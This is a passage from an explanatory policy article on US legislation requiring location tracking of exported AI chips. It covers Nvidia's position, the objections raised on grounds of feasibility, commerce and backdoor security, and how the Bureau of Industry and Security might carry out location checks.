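Supporters tried to attach the bill and two others to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and the Match Act would restrict sales of the machines that make them.

The three bills came up while Congress was questioning Nvidia about how its chips had reached China. On 1 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to meet three House committees in private, according to The Business Times, and its general counsel, Tim Teter, was due to meet them the next day. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang in public about Nvidia's compliance with export controls.

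Shortly before that hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to add the three measures to the defence bill, people familiar with the matter told Eastland (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). House and Senate leaders had already agreed. Both chambers still had to pass the final package, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act seemed likely to become law. But lobbying can remove a measure even at this late stage. In 2025 Nvidia led a successful campaign, with White House support, to take a different chip bill out.

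Eastland says the version going into the package requires "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" that can prevent diversion. Fleet Intelligence already monitors inventory. If Commerce accepted Fleet Intelligence in its current form, the law might add little for H100s and H200s, whose inventory depends on operators reporting truthfully.

### Objections and replies

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". It is reasonable to call ping-based checks untested against a dishonest owner, because the demonstration on an H100 showed that a chip can respond to a ping but not how well the method resists cheating. The word "untested" doesn't fit site audits, which the bill would also accept and which exporters have used for years.

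The claim that chip tracking is infeasible is harder to defend. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said that Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment, so the account rests on the word of a supporter of the bill. Nvidia's actions are consistent with it. By December 2025 the company had built location software and shown it privately, and two and a half weeks after Foster's interview it began requiring some customers to use a tracking tool.

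Another objection is commercial. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He fears that buyers of AI chips will likewise turn to China. He points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

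That growth happened before any law required tracking, so it is better evidence about the effects of sales limits than about those of location checks. A software check is also a lighter burden than treating a product as a weapon. But a buyer who dislikes reporting to the US government could reach the same decision as the satellite buyers. Supporters answer that tracking could make exports easier. An exporter who can show where its chips are has a better case for a licence. The 2025 draft suggests that partner countries might receive larger shipments with less paperwork, and under Huizenga's text, Commerce would be asked to recommend such changes.

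The security objection is that a tracking feature could become a backdoor, a hidden way to access or control a chip. China's cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia for questioning about this after American politicians began to demand location checks. Nvidia replied that its GPUs have no backdoors or kill switches, and that its monitoring software can read data but can't change anything on a chip. According to the Reuters report, software experts say Nvidia could add location checks without weakening its products' security.

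Outside researchers can test part of Nvidia's reply by reading the agent's code, but the code doesn't show what the GPU's firmware does. Even if there is no backdoor, a government may object to the data collection, because the agent continuously reports how busy a data centre is to Nvidia, an American company that now also wants location records from some customers for American audits. Nvidia's assurance that the service was optional held for less than a year, which does not ease concerns about what it might collect next.

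Huizenga's text states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a hardware change for location checks, or a feature that disables a chip outside a permitted area. This is not a ban, because it leaves Commerce's other powers unchanged. The 2025 draft also did not direct Commerce to require anything that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, which the 2026 text loosens slightly to "meaningfully undermine".

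### Who would do the checking

BIS would have to write the rules, review the reports and investigate the failures. IAPS found in July 2026 that BIS was already struggling to carry out its existing checks, mainly because of a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, but IAPS doesn't expect even that to be enough.

In the Johor example, testing 300 chips takes 100 team-hours, so six visits a year take 600. A hundred such sites would need 60,000 team-hours a year, or about 33 teams working 1,800 hours each. This excludes travel, searches for undeclared chips and the investigation of failures.

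IAPS therefore recommends methods that use existing technology and don't require many more officials. It compares three ways of checking a chip's location:

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visit to the site | Effective | Expensive and labour-intensive |
| Inspection by video | Needs fewer resources than a visit | Easier to stage, or to fake with AI |
| Delay-based check | Nearly continuous, at fairly low cost | Reveals little during shipping and storage |

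It suggests using delay-based checks first and following up anomalies by video or in person, with routine visits only for high-risk exports. CSET reached a similar combination through simulations. The main difficulty is the period before installation. In the alleged Supermicro scheme, the servers never reached the data centre that was supposed to use them, so there would have been no normal signal to compare against. If buyers had to enrol their chips within, say, 60 days of delivery, failure to enrol would count as an anomaly.

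BIS could do the checks itself, leave them to exporters, or accredit independent auditors, though no accreditation system exists yet. Leaving them to exporters, as with Nvidia's new requirement, costs the government least but relies on a company that profits from the sales it is checking. BIS could reduce this problem by making a few surprise visits and comparing the results with Nvidia's records.

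IAPS also proposes that exporters check each buyer before a sale by searching corporate filings for hidden owners and comparing the buyer's stated purpose with its actual business. These checks might expose a company that buys $2.5 billion worth of servers but has no space to house them, though forged leases could fool a careless exporter.

Checks on users matter more now that Chinese companies can get computing power without smuggling chips. They can rent GPUs in a country where the chips are legal, and the chips will pass every location check because they have not moved. On 17 November 2026, the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments to Southeast Asian countries where Chinese companies had used chips this way, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to The Standard. Nvidia says it is applying the department's new rules on remote access worldwide. Cloud providers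 must identify their customers to enforce these rules, and they cannot do so with a ping or a timed challenge.
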